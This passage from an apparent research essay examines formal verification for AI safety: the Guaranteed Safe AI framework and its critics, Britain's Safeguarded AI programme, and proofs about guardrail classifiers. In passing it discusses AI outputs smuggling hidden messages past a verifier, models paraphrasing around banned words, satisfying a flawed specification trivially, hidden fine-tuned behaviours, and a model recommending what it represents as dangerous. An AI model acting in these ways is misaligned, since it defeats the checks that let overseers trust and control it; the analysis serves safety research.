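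Conversely, in larger models, an explanation of the parts can remain accurate while a constraint on the whole model fails. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in language models before and after fine-tuning that taught the models hidden or harmful behaviours. Fine-tuning changed how the models behaved but reused functions that the neurons already had. A description of what a neuron does may therefore remain useful after an update, and such descriptions helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

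Lindsey hopes that interpretability will help researchers anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. If it does, they might be able to use an explanation to foresee a failure before an update, which they cannot do with a proof about the old weights. This is still a goal, and reusing neuron functions falls far short of predicting which outputs an update will make possible.

Explanations have carried over to new weights most clearly in very small networks. For example, the same proof strategies gave useful bounds for the 151 Max-of-K networks. The symmetry-based strategy for combining reorderings was less reliable. In both studies, the program still had to calculate a new bound from each network's weights. The explanation served as a plan for the new proof, much as the old tree of cases does for IVAN.

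## What a proof about outputs says about safety

A proof that a model's output f_θ(x) is never in a set of texts U makes people safer only if the texts in U are the harmful ones. Harm depends on what a text means to its reader and on what happens afterwards. For example, "Take two more tablets" is good advice for some patients and could kill others. The proof covers only inputs and outputs, so someone first has to decide which texts to put in U, and a verifier cannot check whether those are the harmful ones.

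### Turning harm into a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To formalise this rule directly, a developer would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids this problem, but the developer then needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Either way, people will disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

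Developers can instead use a proxy for harm that is easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match our judgement of harm in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a model trained to avoid banned words may learn to paraphrase them, and a proof that the banned words never appear would still be correct.

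The behaviour of a whole system can be easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, but they can't fully specify its image classifier, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which covers the effects of outputs as well as the outputs themselves. It has three components:

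- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including the uncertainty about those effects.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system's outputs are released only if they pass the verifier's check. Like a mask in a decoder, this check works regardless of the trained weights, so it doesn't require understanding how the network works internally.

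Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Component | Level 0 | A middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds |
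| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 4: Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where it can calculate how much it has left to check. At level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. The tree search of Wadhwa and colleagues arguably reaches level 9 for a single prompt, but its guarantee is still weak because its specification is only a rule or classifier that flags forbidden text.

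The guarantee also inherits any mistakes in the world model. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If errors are independent and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 99.9%. If the chance of error per step is one in a thousand, that probability falls to 37%, although the proof is the same.

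### Objections to the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and would rather its supporters spent the time examining particular threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Ammann (2025), in the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees about the weights but replies that the framework does not require proofs about them.

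Another critic, Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, argues that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make its software fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that a world model would need detailed data about the starting state of everything relevant.

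Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper, replies that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model that correctly limits a machine's temperature to below 50 degrees does not have to predict the exact temperature. A proof that the machine is safe at every temperature below 50 degrees then holds in the real world, even without complete data about the starting state.

This is a good answer if someone can establish the limit of 50 degrees, but Ammann's main example does not show that people can establish such limits for complicated systems. The example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that uses three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human opponents, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error.

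People are harder to model than physical materials such as rubber. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. For a chatbot, this set would have to be very large, and if a reader might do anything with a text, hardly any text is provably harmless. Ammann accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. It suits areas with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

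Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, world models accurate enough for a safety proof must be possible. But an attacker's model could be much less complete than the one a proof needs, because the attacker has to find only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover every plan.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. In a comment under the essay, a reader, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks. However, the monitor can detect an error only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late if the damage is irreversible.

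Dickson also objects that supporters promise failure rates of zero, whereas engineers normally offer estimates. Ammann answers that a guarantee can also be a proven limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of overheating. Dickson further objects that the owner of a machine cannot tell whether it is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a system, but acknowledges that people would still have to trust the hardware.

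An approved output could also contain a hidden message. Ammann's solution is to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. As a commenter points out, its response time could convey more.

### Designing systems for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that most powerful systems with safety proofs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

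In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, since powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. On this view, engineers should design systems they can prove safe, much as chip designers follow rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. The argument is most convincing when somebody is looking for flaws. But a proof doesn't stop attacks that the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

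The argument over DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI should not synthesise biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant a machine that provably makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board, not a program that works out which sequences are safe.

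The list is much more feasible than the more ambitious plan the original wording suggests. The proof then shows that the machine follows the list, while the board's biologists remain responsible for judging whether the listed sequences are harmless.

Ammann proposes a broader test, which compares every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, whereas the specification Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for DNA synthesis includes toxic chemicals.

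### What the British programme has delivered

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this approach. According to Ammann's May 2026 programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Its original goal was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifier that acts as a gatekeeper.

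The programme has since stopped funding specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, so general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools. In 2026 it also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

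The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven theory projects as closed and eleven as active in September 2026. These projects aim to define languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, one applied team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun testing tools with companies. ARIA does not report there that any AI system is already in use under such a guarantee.

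The comment that appears to be by Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" in early 2025. Another commenter replied that the framework paper was less than a year old. That defence is weaker now, although the programme still has a year to run. Dalrymple has suggested, as one demonstration, a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

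### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proof used to take an enormous amount of expert work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, as "gargantuan". But in 2026, AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics with proofs that computers checked, so the human labour required is no longer a convincing objection in general. Proofs about large networks may still be very hard to find, and some true claims about networks probably have no short proof.

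Experts had long agreed on precise statements of those mathematical problems. No such statement exists for "this chatbot does no harm", and a better prover doesn't supply one. A bad specification can make the proof easier. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does at once.

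Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. But a program that always returns the empty list also meets the specification in every case. Ammann accepts that, as AI produces more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully.

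Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected the hardest problems to be in modelling and specification. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction. Ammann replies that AI can help with specifications too, for example by suggesting changes and looking for surprising cases that a draft permits. An assistant that pointed out that the sorting specification permits an empty list would be very useful, but it could not decide what the specification's writer wanted. Ammann also does not want AI to take over world modelling completely, since its mistakes or hidden aims could then affect the guarantee.

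### A harmful region inside a classifier

Many chatbots rely on a guardrail classifier, a second model that tries to detect harmful text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verified three classifiers that they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of defining harm in words, they used examples:

1. Run 10,000 prompts labelled as toxic through the classifier.
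2. For each prompt, record the vector h that enters the classifier's last layer.
3. Draw a box around these vectors, rotated to fit them closely.
4. Calculate the lowest score that any point in the box can get, and check whether it is above the threshold for flagging a prompt.

The last layer computes σ(w · h + b), where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The lowest score is therefore easy to find, because it occurs when each coordinate of h is at whichever end of its range makes w · h smaller. For example, suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the coordinates range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 1. The score is lowest at (1, 1), where w · h is 1 and the score is about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier provably flags every point in the box.

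None of the three classifiers passed, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. They conclude that all three have "safety holes". But some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. In the small example, a toxic prompt at (0.2, 1) would stretch the box to include a point with a score of 0.35. A single box around all the prompts contains the ones the classifier misses, so the classifier was bound to fail on that box. Running the classifier on the prompts had already revealed those mistakes.

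The smaller boxes might leave out the missed prompts, which would make their failure more informative. But the failing point may not correspond to any text, and the method can't convert it back into a prompt.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. They did this with two thresholds, one that balances missed toxic prompts against false alarms and a cautious one low enough to flag all 100 toxic prompts in a test set. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same.

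| Classifier | Toxic test prompts flagged, balanced threshold | Fitted distribution flagged, balanced threshold | Fitted distribution flagged, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but real prompts may be distributed differently. At the balanced threshold, BERT flagged 86% of the toxic test prompts but only 55% of the distribution meant to represent them, so the distribution probably fits them badly. BERT reached 100% in the last column, but at that threshold it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

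Even a successful proof would be only loosely related to harm. The region represents prompts that a dataset labels as toxic, and Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not cover other dangers, such as help with weapons. They also tested boxes on toxic prompts they had not used to draw the boxes. Llama's single box contained only 23% of these prompts, while GPT-2's contained 83% but also many harmless ones.

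A new toxic prompt may produce a vector outside the region, as can happen with the boxes in the safeNLP benchmark. The most worrying toxic prompts are those that the earlier layers fail to distinguish from harmless ones, and their vectors probably lie among those of harmless prompts.

### Specifying what happens inside the model

A mechanistic explanation might provide a more meaningful region. If researchers could identify the part of a model that represents danger to the user, a developer could specify that the model must never recommend an action while that part is active. This would be a version of the rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful.

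Tegmark and Omohundro hope that interpretability will turn what a network has learned into formal descriptions that people and programs can reason about. Dalrymple and colleagues consider interpretability a possible alternative to their own framework, because researchers could use it to extract an understandable policy (the rules by which a system chooses its actions) and prove that policy safe without a separate world model. But they suspect that this would often be harder. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. They regard interpretability as useful but do not think it can provide assurances as strong as those from formal verification.

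A specification about internal concepts also requires a reliable way to detect them. Current feature readings in language models often change a lot when someone rephrases a sentence, so a proof about these features might have little to do with the concepts they are labelled with. Even a perfect detector of what the model represents as dangerous would miss any danger that the model does not represent that way.

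That limitation matters less for deliberate deception. If a model recommends something it represents as dangerous, the problem is the mismatch between its advice and its internal state, which a specification about outputs alone cannot express. To prove that this never happens, researchers would have to show that the detector responds whenever the model represents the danger, not only on the prompts they have tested.
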